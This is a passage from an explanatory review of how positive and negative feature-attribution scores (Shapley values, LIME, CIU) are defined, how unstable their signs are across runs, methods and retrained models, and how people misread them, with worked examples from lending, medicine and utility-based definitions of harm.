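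Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) avoid the problem in *Explanations are a Means to an End* by valuing an explanation before anyone knows what it will show. They too begin with actions, states, a utility function and prior probabilities. They define the value of a piece of information as how much it would improve an ideal decision-maker's result, averaged over everything it might reveal. Evidence that raises the probability of bias in some cases must lower it in others, so a chart is not counted as valuable just because it is alarming.

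In the medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The utility is 1 if the biopsy finds a disease, 0 if it finds nothing, and a constant between 0 and 1 if there is no biopsy. With the constant at 0.5, an ideal doctor orders a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 0.5. A feature that raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.4 would have a large attribution but no effect on the decision, while one that raises it from 0.45 to 0.55 would change the decision. The utility function rates the doctor's choice rather than how good the outcome is for the patient, and few patients would agree that a biopsy that finds disease is the best possible result.

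Guo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of value. The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the information in the case. The human-complementary value is the part of this that people aren't already using, and the behavioural value is how much people improve when they see the explanation. They prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them, so such explanations can only help people who don't extract everything from the features on their own.

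The framework's measures were applied to an earlier experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heatmaps made with LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlapped, so much of the benefit may have had little to do with which words LIME chose. Judging attributions by whether they help people can therefore mislead. The framework also gives a single value to a whole explanation, so it can show that the explanation is useful but not which features in it are good.

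### What makes something harmful

"Harmful" requires more than "bad". Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define it with a causal model, a utility function from 0 to 1 and a default utility, d. An event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the utility of the outcome is below d.
- H2: the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

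The harm is strict if it also meets a third condition, H3, that the alternative would not in fact have led to something worse.

Two examples from Beckers and colleagues show why judging harm requires a default as well as a causal model and a utility function. Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs but keeps them, and he considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The two stories have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities. Yet it seems odd to call Robin harmed, and much less odd to say this of an American waiter, who depends on tips and nearly always gets one. In their account, the difference comes from the default, because the waiter can expect a tip and Robin has no reason to expect golf clubs. In a European country where tips are not customary, the default changes and the waiter is not harmed either.

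For the applicant whom the small lender refused, the definition can classify a feature as harmful even though its Shapley value is positive. Let approval have a utility of 1 and refusal 0, and let the lender's formula be the causal model. A repayment record of 0.6, rather than 0.82, caused a refusal rather than an approval, so it meets H2. If people like this applicant can normally expect a loan, the repayment record also meets H1 and was harmful, despite its Shapley value of +0.05. The same is true of income and length of credit history. If new borrowers normally expect a refusal, the three features were not harmful but merely failed to help.

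The default is how well off the person could expect to be. It differs from the baseline, which may look similar but is based on what the model outputs for other people. The lender's average applicant fails, so an applicant can be above the baseline and still fall short of any reasonable default.

*Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper, measures harm as the shortfall from the default or from the utility of the alternative, whichever is lower. If the default is a customary tip of 20%, or 0.2, a diner who leaves 5% when they might have left 50% harms the waiter by 0.15 rather than 0.45.

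Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead of a default utility. They compare what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under that action:

harm = Σ over y* of P(y* under the default action, given what happened) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

Here y is the actual outcome, y* is a possible outcome under the default action, and U is the utility function of the person affected. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

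Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is the same. Only the second treatment kills people who would have lived without it, and they make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of patients.

| Treatment | Survival | Benefit | Harm | Benefit minus harm |
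|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Suppose a model predicts survival from the choice of treatment, with "no treatment" as the baseline. Its output rises from 0.5 to 0.8 for each of two treatments, so both get an attribution of +0.3. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference in expected utility always equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. A signed score can therefore be correct without showing how much harm a treatment does. Separating the benefit from the harm requires knowing who would have survived without treatment, which can't be determined from survival rates alone.

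The two accounts disagree about some cases, such as when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula gives zero harm because the doctor took that action. Beckers and colleagues regard this as clearly wrong, and their own definition can count it as harm because it compares outcomes instead of actions. Their objection is convincing in this case, but their definition requires someone to justify a default utility.

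### Harm to the model's accuracy

A feature can also be harmful by making the model less accurate. When Shapley values divide up the model's loss (its error) instead of its output, a positive value means the feature made the prediction worse.

Unlike ordinary attributions, these scores depend on the actual outcome. Suppose a model's baseline prediction is a 0.5 chance that an applicant will repay, and one feature raises it to 0.8. The feature's attribution to the output is +0.3. If the applicant repays, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.04, so the feature's attribution to the loss is −0.21. If the applicant defaults, the error rises to 0.64 and the attribution is +0.39. The feature is favourable in both cases for an applicant who wants the loan, but a lender who wants accurate predictions is helped by it in the first case and harmed in the second. The feature lowers the average squared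 error if more than 65% of such applicants repay.

A loss function is a utility function with the sign reversed, and it represents the utility of whoever wants the predictions to be accurate. People can also disagree about which loss function to use. Watson uses a German credit data set whose documentation recommends treating approving a bad borrower as five times as costly as refusing a good one. If a feature leads a lender to approve a group of people it would otherwise refuse, and 70% of them repay, the share of correct decisions goes up. But for every ten people, the lender avoids seven errors that cost 1 each and makes three that cost 5 each, so its costs rise by 8.

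### Whether this makes explanations subjective

A critic could object that an explanation is no longer about the model if it changes with the person's wishes. For example, a lender might choose a utility function that makes its refusals look kind to applicants. Patil and Främling (2023), in *Context, Utility and Influence of an Explanation*, accept that people assign utilities subjectively and call this a strength because it lets them express their priorities. It does, but this would hardly reassure an applicant who suspects that the lender chose the utilities to suit its own priorities.

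A better reply is that other people can check a utility function once someone has stated it, as an example from Patil and Främling shows. One job pays $80,000 with a long commute, and another pays $60,000 with a short one. The salaries have utilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the commutes have utilities of 0.3 and 0.5. Salary has a weight of 60% and commuting 40%. Patil and Främling calculate the first job's score as 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.68, but this uses the second job's commute utility. The correct score is 0.60. Any reader can find this mistake and see that it doesn't affect the choice, because the second job scores only 0.50. The second job would win only if salary had a weight below 40%.

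Subjective judgement enters only through the inputs. Two people who use the same model, data, baseline and utility function will get the same Shapley values if they compute them exactly, whatever they think of the result. An ordinary chart of signed scores also depends on someone's choice of baseline and output scale, and it looks more objective only when those choices aren't stated.

An exact utility function is sometimes unnecessary. When the utility is unknown, Guo and colleagues suggest analysing a class of decision problems and looking at the worst case. The scale example suggests a similar check for signs. Suppose adding a feature never lowers the output, whichever other features are present and whichever reference case supplies the missing values. The feature then can't get a negative Shapley value under the utility function of anyone who prefers a higher output. If adding the feature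 raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others, the sign may depend on how much each person values each change.

No check can settle whose utility function should count. Beckers and colleagues usually use that of the person affected, but suggest that a parent's may be the right one for deciding whether going without ice cream harms a child. They also describe a self-driving car that steers into a fence, injuring its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse crash into a stationary car. The manufacturer allowed only two options, steering into the fence or doing nothing. Given only those options, the car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him. Bob says that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting him as a third option, and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Applying the definition doesn't settle the dispute, but it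 shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which alternatives to count and how well Bob drives.

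## Whether the signs agree across methods, runs and models

A loan applicant who has chosen a baseline and a utility function still needs the signs to stay the same each time the software is run. More computing time can prevent sign changes caused by random sampling, but not those caused by switching to a method that defines the score differently or by retraining the model.

### Running the same method again

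In his 2023 comparison, Främling ran each method 50 times on the same instance. One test used the linear function 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₄ with every feature at its average of 0.5, so every Shapley value should be zero. The Shapley estimates averaged between −0.001 and +0.004, and the LIME scores between −0.003 and +0.001. But in a single run, either method could give any feature a positive or negative sign, and the sign changed at random between runs. Contextual influence was exactly zero in every run.

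Scores vary between runs because the software estimates the Shapley value from a random sample of cases. If it compares the instance with 100 randomly drawn cases from Främling's data, the standard error of x₁'s score is about 0.012. A score whose true value is 0.012 then has the wrong sign in about one run in six, while one of 0.04 almost never does. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

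Contextual influence is steadier because its sampling is exact for a linear function. However, Främling was testing his own method against two competing methods, and consistent signs can still be wrong.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports a larger test, with five runs per case and 100 background cases in each run. In one example, a model confidently predicts that a loan applicant is a bad risk. The top three features in the first run are the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the second run, with the same model and applicant, they are savings, the checking account and credit history. The paper measures sizes and rankings rather than signs, so it doesn't show how often a feature's sign changed. Summarising the background data by clusters made the runs more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since the scores could move far from those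 calculated with the full background data.

### Three methods on the same case

Främling's second test function was not linear:

f(x) = 0.7x₁ sin(10x₁) + 0.3x₂ sin(10x₂) + x₃² + 2x₄⁴ − 1.5x₄²

He trained a model made of decision trees to imitate it, and the match was almost perfect (R² = 0.992). He explained a case whose output was close to the average. The scores are averages over 50 runs.

| Feature | Contextual influence | Shapley value | LIME |
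|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0.63 | −0.025 | −0.031 | −0.049 |
| x₂ = 0.63 | −0.011 | −0.015 | −0.021 |
| x₃ = 0.59 | −0.049 | +0.011 | +0.095 |
| x₄ = 0.81 | −0.075 | −0.040 | +0.216 |

The methods agree about x₁ and x₂ but not about x₃ and x₄. Noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since averaging 50 runs removes most of it. The formula explains it better, and because its features don't interact, each can be checked separately.

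When x₃ is 0.59, it adds 0.59² = 0.348 to the output. The average of x₃² in the training data is 0.342, so the Shapley value is slightly positive. The midpoint between the worst and best result is 0.5, so contextual influence is negative. LIME, with its default four bins, compares values between 0.5 and 0.75 with values outside that bin. The calculation used for the refused applicant's LIME scores gives about +0.08 here, close to the measured +0.095.

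For x₄ the binning matters more. Its part of the formula equals −0.123 at 0.81, below both the training average (−0.082) and the midpoint (0.109), so the first two methods give a minus. But this part climbs steeply as x₄ approaches 1, and its average over LIME's top bin, from 0.75 to 1, is +0.064, against −0.155 over the other bins. The difference is +0.22, almost exactly the measured score. LIME's plus sign is correct for the bin as a whole but not for the value 0.81.

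So each sign is correct under its method's definition, and more sampling would not reconcile them. Agreement between methods also does not show whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. All three methods give x₁ and x₂ a minus sign, but by the formula, a small increase in any of the four features would raise the output.

Främling's results for real data are harder to use. His Titanic model gave Johnny D, the eight-year-old boy, a 63.6% chance of survival. The three methods agreed on the signs of five of the seven features. LIME gave the opposite sign from the other two for the boy's fare (−0.060 for contextual influence, −0.056 for Shapley and +0.090 for LIME) and for the number of parents or children aboard (−0.244, −0.011 and +0.023).

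Several entries in these tables look wrong, however. Most of the contextual influences for the Titanic model and the Adult income model are twice what the paper's formula gives. Doubling a score doesn't affect its sign, but other errors might. The influence of −0.244 would require a utility of 0, but the table gives a utility of 0.332, which would make the influence about −0.08 even on the doubled scale. Johnny D's Shapley values add up to more than his predicted chance of survival (0.754 in total), which is impossible with any baseline. In the Adult table, capital gain has a negative score under all three methods, although the text describes the person's capital gain as among the best possible. The results for the known functions are much better evidence than these tables.

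### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 19 of them regarded opposite signs on a top feature as a disagreement. One interviewee had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy contributed positively to a loan denial and another in which it contributed negatively.

Sign agreement is the share of the top k features that appear in both methods' top-k lists with the same sign. If two top-five lists have four features in common, and three of these have matching signs, sign agreement is 0.6. A low figure can therefore mean that the signs conflict or that the lists contain different features.

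Krishna and colleagues tested LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that estimates scores by sampling) on an image classifier and found a sign agreement of 0.922. Feature agreement, which ignores signs, was 0.954. The ratio of the two suggests that about 97% of the shared features had the same sign, so more than half of the shortfall in sign agreement came from differences in which features the methods listed. For a model that sorts news articles, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on a stricter measure that requires the same feature, sign and position. These figures are for older models, and the researchers limited sampling noise by using large samples or running the methods until the scores settled.

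Their tests on tabular data included four methods based on a neural network's slopes. The plain slope agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over slightly altered copies of the instance. Integrated Gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies the slope by the feature's value. But the plain slope and SmoothGrad both disagreed strongly with the other two methods.

This is probably because slopes show the direction of a feature's effect, while the other two methods measure its contribution. When the signs of the two differ, as they do for the refused loan applicant's credit history, a measure of sign agreement counts a conflict even though both explanations are correct.

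### Checking signs against a known answer

Two methods can agree on a sign and both be wrong, so *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network whose weights were set by hand, which means the correct signs follow from its construction. Each image has four coloured patches on a dark background, and the network counts the pixels of each colour and picks the most common one. It converts the counts into probabilities that add up to 1, so pixels of the winning colour have a true contribution of +1, pixels of the other three colours −1, and background pixels 0.

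Zhang and colleagues compared each pixel's score a with its true contribution g:

precision = Σ|a × g| / Σ|a|

recall = Σ|a × g| / Σ|g|

Precision is low when a method gives large scores to the wrong pixels, and recall is low when it gives small scores to the right ones. A method passed the test if its F₁ score, which combines the two, was at least 0.5. This score was calculated once for all contributing pixels regardless of sign, then separately for positive and negative contributions.

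A four-pixel example shows how much difference the signs can make. The two pixels with the winning colour score +0.6 and −1, and the two with other colours score −0.6 and +1. Ignoring signs, precision is 1, recall is 0.8 and F₁ is 0.89. For positive contributions alone, precision is 0.375, because 0.6 of the 1.6 in positive scores is on a pixel with the winning colour. Recall is then 0.3 and F₁ is 0.33.

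DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, passed when signs were ignored but failed for both positive and negative contributions, with low precision and recall on each. The paper plots these values without listing them. On a photograph, DeepSHAP also gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, though nobody knows the correct signs there.

The baseline may partly explain the wrong signs. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSHAP with a black baseline, (0, 0, 0), although the true background colour was (20, 20, 20). They had designed the network to respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, including black. Integrated Gradients failed the test with black and passed with the true background. The paper has no such comparison for DeepSHAP, so it's unclear how many of its errors came from the method and how many from the baseline. Users of real models rarely know the right baseline,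 so the failure matters whichever was the cause.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* measures how well SHAP scores capture the importance and direction of features inside a trained network. The researchers changed the features and compared the effects with the SHAP scores, using ten random draws of 20 features. With a linear model on top of the features, the correlation averaged 0.26 for importance (interval 0.149 to 0.382) and −0.02 for direction (interval −0.155 to 0.125). With a small neural network instead, the averages were 0.19 for importance and −0.06 for direction. SHAP was modestly informative about importance, but there was no evidence in these tests that it could identify direction. Ten draws from one setting can't show how common the problem is.

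### Interactions and correlated features

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement between methods to how much of an interaction each method credits to each feature, and to whether it accounts for correlations when it fills in missing values. When features neither interact nor correlate, the methods considered in the paper agree.

Their example is the model 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, where X₂ is equally likely to be −1 or 1. A method that measures the effect of X₁ alone gives it a score of 0, because the effects for the two values of X₂ cancel out. A method that assigns the whole interaction to X₁ gives it 3x₁x₂, and the Shapley value is half of this. If an analyst splits the data by X₂, all three methods give 3x₁ where X₂ is 1 and −3x₁ where it is −1. The sign is different in each half, so a single sign for X₁ over the whole data set would have been meaningless.

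The correlation between X₃ and X₄ can affect X₄'s score. In the example, X₃ is also −1 or 1, and X₄ varies around X₃ with a standard deviation of 1, so a high X₄ suggests that X₃ is 1. A method that uses this information adds the expected value of X₃ to X₄'s own effect. With a weight of 2 on X₄, this changes only the size of the score. If the weight were −0.5, it could also change the sign. At x₄ = 1, the expected value of X₃ is 0.76, so a method that uses the correlation would give −0.5 + 0.76 = +0.26, while one that ignores it would give −0.5. As with the removal firm's hiring model, only the sign from the method that ignores the correlation describes how the model uses the feature.

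GRANITE searches for ways to split the data that make two methods' scores as similar as possible. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly bicycle rentals with three types of model. In the test data, 21% to 42% of the original disagreement remained after one level of splitting, and 2% to 16% after three levels, which produce up to eight groups. One useful split separated working days, when rentals peak in the rush hours, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon.

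This is good evidence that interactions and correlations cause most of the disagreement in that data set. However, the percentages measure how much the scores differ, not how many signs conflict. Herbinger and colleagues also warn that effects that change gradually may require many groups, which makes the explanation harder to read.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes another way to get agreement, which is to train models so that different explanation methods agree about them, with the amount of disagreement as an adjustable setting. This may produce models that are easier to explain. But if a model is trained to make two methods agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the signs are correct.

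### Models that fit equally well

Retraining a model can change the sign of even exact scores from a single method, because many models may fit the same data about equally well. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) considers every model of a given type whose error stays below a chosen limit, and reports a feature's sign only if it is the same in all of them.

For linear models, they can calculate the range of scores exactly. Suppose the small lender had estimated its weights from data instead of choosing them. Their result implies that models within the limit can have any weight in the range

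w ± √(Δ / [V(1 − R²)])

Here w is the best-fitting weight, Δ is the extra mean squared error allowed, V is the feature's variance, and R² is the share of this variance that the other features can predict. Income has a weight of 0.3 and, if it is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a variance of 1/12. With Δ = 0.002 and no correlation between income and the other features, the weight can be anything from about 0.15 to 0.45, so every acceptable model gives a high income a positive score. If the other features predict 81% of the variance in income, the range widens to between −0.06 and 0.66, so some acceptable models count a high income against the applicant.

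Laberge and colleagues applied the method to house prices, after removing features that were strongly correlated with others. For the cheapest house, which sold for about $52,000, the best-fitting model gave the lack of a garage a clearly negative score. But when they included models with up to $200 more error, the models disagreed on the sign. For the third most expensive house, all the models gave the very large garage a positive score. The reliability of a sign can therefore vary with the instance as well as the feature.

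Their most sensitive example concerns COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. They trained models to imitate its scores and compared two men. One was a 22-year-old African-American man with no prior offences and a COMPAS score of 6, and the other was a 54-year-old white man with three priors and a score of 3. For the best-fitting model, Integrated Gradients, with the older man as the baseline, attributed part of the difference to race. But race had a negative attribution in some models whose loss was at most 2% higher. The younger man's age had a positive attribution in all the models and remained the most important feature.

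This doesn't show that COMPAS is free of racial bias. The imitations used 7 features, while the real tool uses 137 factors, and Laberge and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept. The example shows that their data could not determine the sign for race. The objection matters less when someone wants to know why one model produced an output. If the lender used the best-fitting model to refuse an applicant, the signs in other models it might have used don't change how that model produced the refusal.

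Recent studies confirm that retraining a model can change its explanations, but most don't count sign reversals. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining with different random seeds gave unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. That figure doesn't measure sign reversals, because two features with scores of +0.20 and +0.21 can swap places while both stay positive. The paper recommends averaging importance over at least 25 models, which brings the rate of swaps below 1%. Averaging signed scores would be riskier, because opposite signs can cancel. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, retraining generally changed explanations more than drawing new background data did on the smaller data sets (fewer than 1,000 cases), but less on the larger ones (about 45,000).

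*Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026) measures sign agreement more directly, in an audit of explanations from field trials over several years. For 2024, weighted sign agreement was 0.831 for main effects and 0.549 for interactions between genotype and environment. Random signs would agree about half the time, so the signs for interactions were barely better than chance. The signs come from regression coefficients and SHAP only supplies the weights, so these figures don't test SHAP's own signs. The researchers also added this measure after their main evaluation. On a related measure of similarity, main effects were more consistent than interactions in every year from 2020 to 2024, but less consistent in 2019.

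## How people read positive and negative scores

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a score's sign even when the sign is stable and its baseline is clearly stated. Only experiments that set a task with a right answer, such as predicting the model's output, can show whether people read a score correctly. Other experiments ask people whether they like an explanation or feel they understand it.

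### Bleeding or not

Knapič, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain*, compared LIME, SHAP and CIU. Främling, who devised CIU, is a co-author. Sixty people with university degrees but non-medical backgrounds looked at 16 images of the gut from a swallowed camera and decided whether each showed bleeding. They then judged the same images again with explanations of a neural network's classifications. Each method's explanations were shown to 20 people. In a final task, participants judged whether the explanations for 12 other images were correct, and five were wrong.

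| Average per person | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses without explanation (of 16) | 13.95 | 14.05 | 14.30 |
| Correct diagnoses with explanation (of 16) | 14.15 | 13.40 | 14.90 |
| Explanations judged correctly (of 12) | 8.85 | 8.65 | 10.25 |
| Satisfaction (0 to 5) | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.75 |
| Minutes taken | 15.6 | 23.2 | 16.3 |

The evidence for the paper's conclusion that CIU did best is weak. None of the three methods significantly changed the number of correct diagnoses. With explanations, the CIU group correctly diagnosed 1.5 more images than the SHAP group, a difference that is significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.036) but not in a two-tailed one (p = 0.073). The clearest result is that the CIU group was better than the LIME group at telling correct explanations from wrong ones (two-tailed p = 0.018), but even this would not be significant after a standard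 correction for testing seven hypotheses. The SHAP group's average fell while its median rose from 14 to 15, so a few people who did badly may account for the drop.

A bigger problem is that the CIU group never saw importance and utility as separate quantities, so the experiment can't show whether separating them helps. LIME and CIU each drew a yellow outline around the areas that supported the classification, while SHAP coloured supporting areas green and contradicting areas red. The experiment may instead show that a single outline is easier to use than two colours, which would fit with the SHAP group needing about seven minutes longer.

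Satisfaction did not reliably predict performance. Participants were significantly more satisfied with SHAP than with LIME, but they made slightly fewer correct diagnoses with it. More satisfied participants tended to diagnose more images correctly in the SHAP group but fewer in the LIME group.

### Whether CIU is easier to interpret

Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, a survey of explanation methods for engineering models, that empirical studies confirm that CIU is easier to interpret. Their only citation for this is a 2024 paper by Hakkoum, Idri and Abnane on techniques for explaining models of numerical medical data. This is thin support for a claim about several studies, and the paper's title mentions neither CIU nor an experiment with readers.

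The other support for the claim is mostly theoretical. Westberg and Främling argue from philosophy and cognitive science that people weigh both importance and utility when they decide, so an explanation that contains both should suit lay people as well as experts. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they did not test it with people. Anjomshoae and colleagues, who put CI and CU into words, left usability in real settings to future work.

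No published experiment seems to have shown one group signed bars and another group CI and CU, then checked what each group inferred. The refused loan applicant would be a good test case. Researchers could ask which single feature, if improved as far as possible, would raise the applicant's score most. The answer is the repayment record, which has the only positive bar. Readers who take a positive bar to mean "nothing to fix here" would get this wrong, while readers who saw an importance of 0.5 and a utility of 0.6 might get it right. But if the software turned that 0.6 into the phrase "this value is good", readers of the CIU chart might make the same mistake.

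### Adding up the bars

To study how people reason with scores, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting which of two labels a model would give a case, such as a wine described by five measurements. Each student did two sessions of ten cases and saw either no scores, unsigned scores or signed scores throughout each session. After each prediction, the student learned what the model had decided.

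With signed scores, all the students ended up adding the bars on each side and choosing the label with the larger total. Many looked only at the largest bars unless the case was close. With unsigned scores, their strategies varied. Some guessed each feature's direction from earlier cases and then added the scores. Others recalled cases with similar values on the highest-scoring features. A few ignored the feature values and looked for patterns in the scores, such as "if vinegar taint is more important than alcohol, it's type 1". Bin Rawshan and colleagues call this last strategy flawed because a feature's importance depends on its value.

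So with signed scores, people don't have to guess the direction of each contribution, and adding the scores is correct when they sum to the output. But a student could add the bars and predict the label correctly without reading the feature names or knowing whether more alcohol would raise or lower the model's output. The experiment also can't show whether people see a positive bar as good, because the researchers replaced labels such as "low-quality wine" with neutral ones to avoid negative connotations.

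In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants had to change a case until the model's prediction flipped, a task that depends on the direction of effect. Some worked from the attributions they remembered. One participant reasoned that width had "always been a big positive factor" and changed it until the prediction seemed likely to flip. This shortcut worked in that study, even when the explanation was hidden. It works whenever increasing a feature moves the output in the same direction over the feature's whole range, but it fails in the valley-shaped model, where reducing x from 0.1 to lower the output would raise it instead.

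### Filling the gaps

A chart of scores leaves a lot out, and people don't always notice. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 participants four kinds of explanation: feature importance, counterfactuals (the smallest change that would alter the outcome), a picture of the model's decision boundary, and the model's structure. For each kind, participants judged one statement about something the explanation conveyed and one about something it didn't.

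Feature importance and decision boundary explanations were the easiest to understand, but also the most likely to mislead people about what they left out. When judging statements about what an explanation conveyed, people who were right were more confident than those who were wrong, but the reverse held for statements about what it left out. Asking readers how sure they are would therefore fail to catch errors about what an explanation leaves out.

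Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi looked at how these errors arise in *Explanation Navigator* (2026). They interviewed nine people about a model that decides whether to raise an applicant's credit-card limit, and showed them SHAP bars, a counterfactual and a curve of how the output changes as one feature varies. Participants usually read correctly what each explanation contained. When they needed something it didn't contain, they often made up an assumption about how the explanation worked and reasoned from that. The paper opens with a hypothetical user who sees a negative score and wrongly infers that the feature should be increased.

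The researchers think participants misread the curve when they used its features to judge how important an input was. This is debatable, since CI measures the height that such a curve covers. Whether the participants were wrong depends on which feature of the curve they used and what "important" was supposed to mean.

Giving people more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct a misreading they had already formed. This suggests that putting a curve beside each SHAP bar may not be enough to correct misreadings of SHAP. A chatbot did help when it first explained why people couldn't use the chart they had to answer their question, and then gave them one they could use. In an online study with 316 participants, this significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions, for both SHAP bars and curves.

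Specialists make mistakes too. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* describes how a published discussion of a simulated taxi misrepresented the scores for the taxi's position because it covered only some of the feature combinations behind each score. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under the EU's data-protection law. Their opinions of SHAP plots ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". Two thought the plots could mislead people, and another suggested that plain text would suit the average consumer better.

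Readers can't rely on colour to tell positive scores from negative ones, because conventions differ. SHAP's waterfall charts show positive contributions in red and negative ones in blue, but the SHAP images in Knapič and colleagues' experiment used red for evidence against the class.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

People can give the highest ratings to the wrong display. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), people rated their experience from 0 to 5. The group that got no explanation gave the highest average rating, 3.95, followed by the LIME group with 3.60 and then the SHAP group. The paper suggests that this was because the study was less complicated without explanations.

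Trust is also a poor measure of how well people understand a chart. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared SHAP, LIME and other charts of biased models, with the same feature order and contributions in each. It found that comprehension and trust were inversely related. This makes sense because someone who understands a chart well enough to see the bias has good reason to trust the model less. A designer who chose the most trusted chart could therefore choose the one people understood least.

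Clinical evaluations can have a similar weakness. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study of sepsis prediction in which physicians ranked the key features before seeing the LIME explanation. Agreement between the two rankings would show that the explanation matches medical opinion, but not that physicians can use it to predict what the model would do with a different patient.

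### From a positive score to a "risk factor"

A SHAP value describes only how a feature contributes to a model's output. In medicine, people may be tempted to call a feature with a positive value a "risk factor" and one with a negative value a "protective factor", but these terms suggest that changing the feature would change the patient's health. The survey of clinical systems describes one that uses SHAP values to display "risk contributors", a term that suggests the same thing.

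A feature can raise a model's prediction without causing the outcome. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a liver-disease model that gives one patient a 0.76 probability of disease. The largest contribution, +0.30, comes from a blood level of 324 for AST, an enzyme that damaged liver cells release. The score is reasonable because a high AST level is good evidence of liver disease, but AST doesn't cause the damage. A drug that removed AST from the blood without healing the liver would lower the model's prediction and leave the patient just as ill.

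The sign of a score can be even less related to a patient's interests when the model predicts something other than illness. *EngageTriBoost* (2026) explains a model that predicts who will log in to a digital mental-health programme. Chronic pain and suicidal thoughts have positive scores, and heavier drinking has a negative one. Suicidal thoughts raise the predicted chance of a login, but that does not make them favourable. The paper describes the scores accurately, if clumsily, with phrases such as "positive SHAP attribution toward login prediction".

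Calling every highly ranked feature either "risk" or "protective" also assumes that each one has a direction, but many highly ranked features in the simulated data of *φ-Table* had no reliable direction. The researchers designed two features to have straight-line effects, one to have the same effect at both extremes, and two to matter only together. Others were proxies, mixtures or noise. Over 100 repetitions, the method always recovered the right sign for the straight-line features.

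How a method splits an interaction can also determine which label a feature gets. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) compares a patient without heart disease, whose cholesterol is 240, with a patient who has the disease, whose cholesterol is 258. The two also differ in their maximum heart rate and in a measurement from an exercise test. About 0.010 of the difference in the model's output comes from these three features acting together. Splitting that amount equally gives cholesterol +0.0034. The paper's own method, which follows the output as all three features change together, gives cholesterol −0.0044 and the other two +0.0069 and +0.0077. According to the paper, the equal split could lead doctors to treat the wrong feature.

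The paper's own wording shows how easily positive and negative scores can be misread. One caption calls the interaction "beneficial", although it pushes the prediction towards disease. The text also says that reducing cholesterol would suppress the interaction, which seems backwards, because if a rise in cholesterol weakens the interaction, a fall should strengthen it. In any case, neither score shows what lowering cholesterol would do to a patient's heart.

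Published warnings about this are fairly general. The reinforcement-learning paper says that people who build explanations from attributions risk "misplaced causal inference", and it calls for user studies. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) argues that users without a technical background need to know the methods' limitations. No one seems to have counted how many clinical papers interpret SHAP signs as risk and protective factors, or tested experimentally whether doctors choose different treatments when they read "risk factor" instead of "raised the model's prediction".

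### When a language model chooses the words

ContextualSHAP is a package that sends SHAP scores and charts to an OpenAI model, which writes an explanation in prose. Developers can supply readable names and descriptions for the features, background on the task, the language, and whether the reader is an expert. There is no setting specifically for which outcome the reader wants, so words such as "safer" come from the language model unless the developer has put them in the background text. In CIU, by contrast, people choose the labels in advance.

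The sample text for the liver patient, written by GPT-4o, is mostly careful. For example, it describes AST as pushing the prediction towards liver disease. But it says that a negative score for the enzyme ALT indicates that the patient's level "might be in a safer range", when the score only shows that the level lowered the prediction relative to the baseline. It also says that a score of −0.02 for creatinine "slightly reduces the chance of liver disease", which describes a change in the model's output as a change in the patient's health. It adds that the patient's high level of another enzyme, GGT, is possibly due to alcohol, although the data contain only laboratory results and demographic details.

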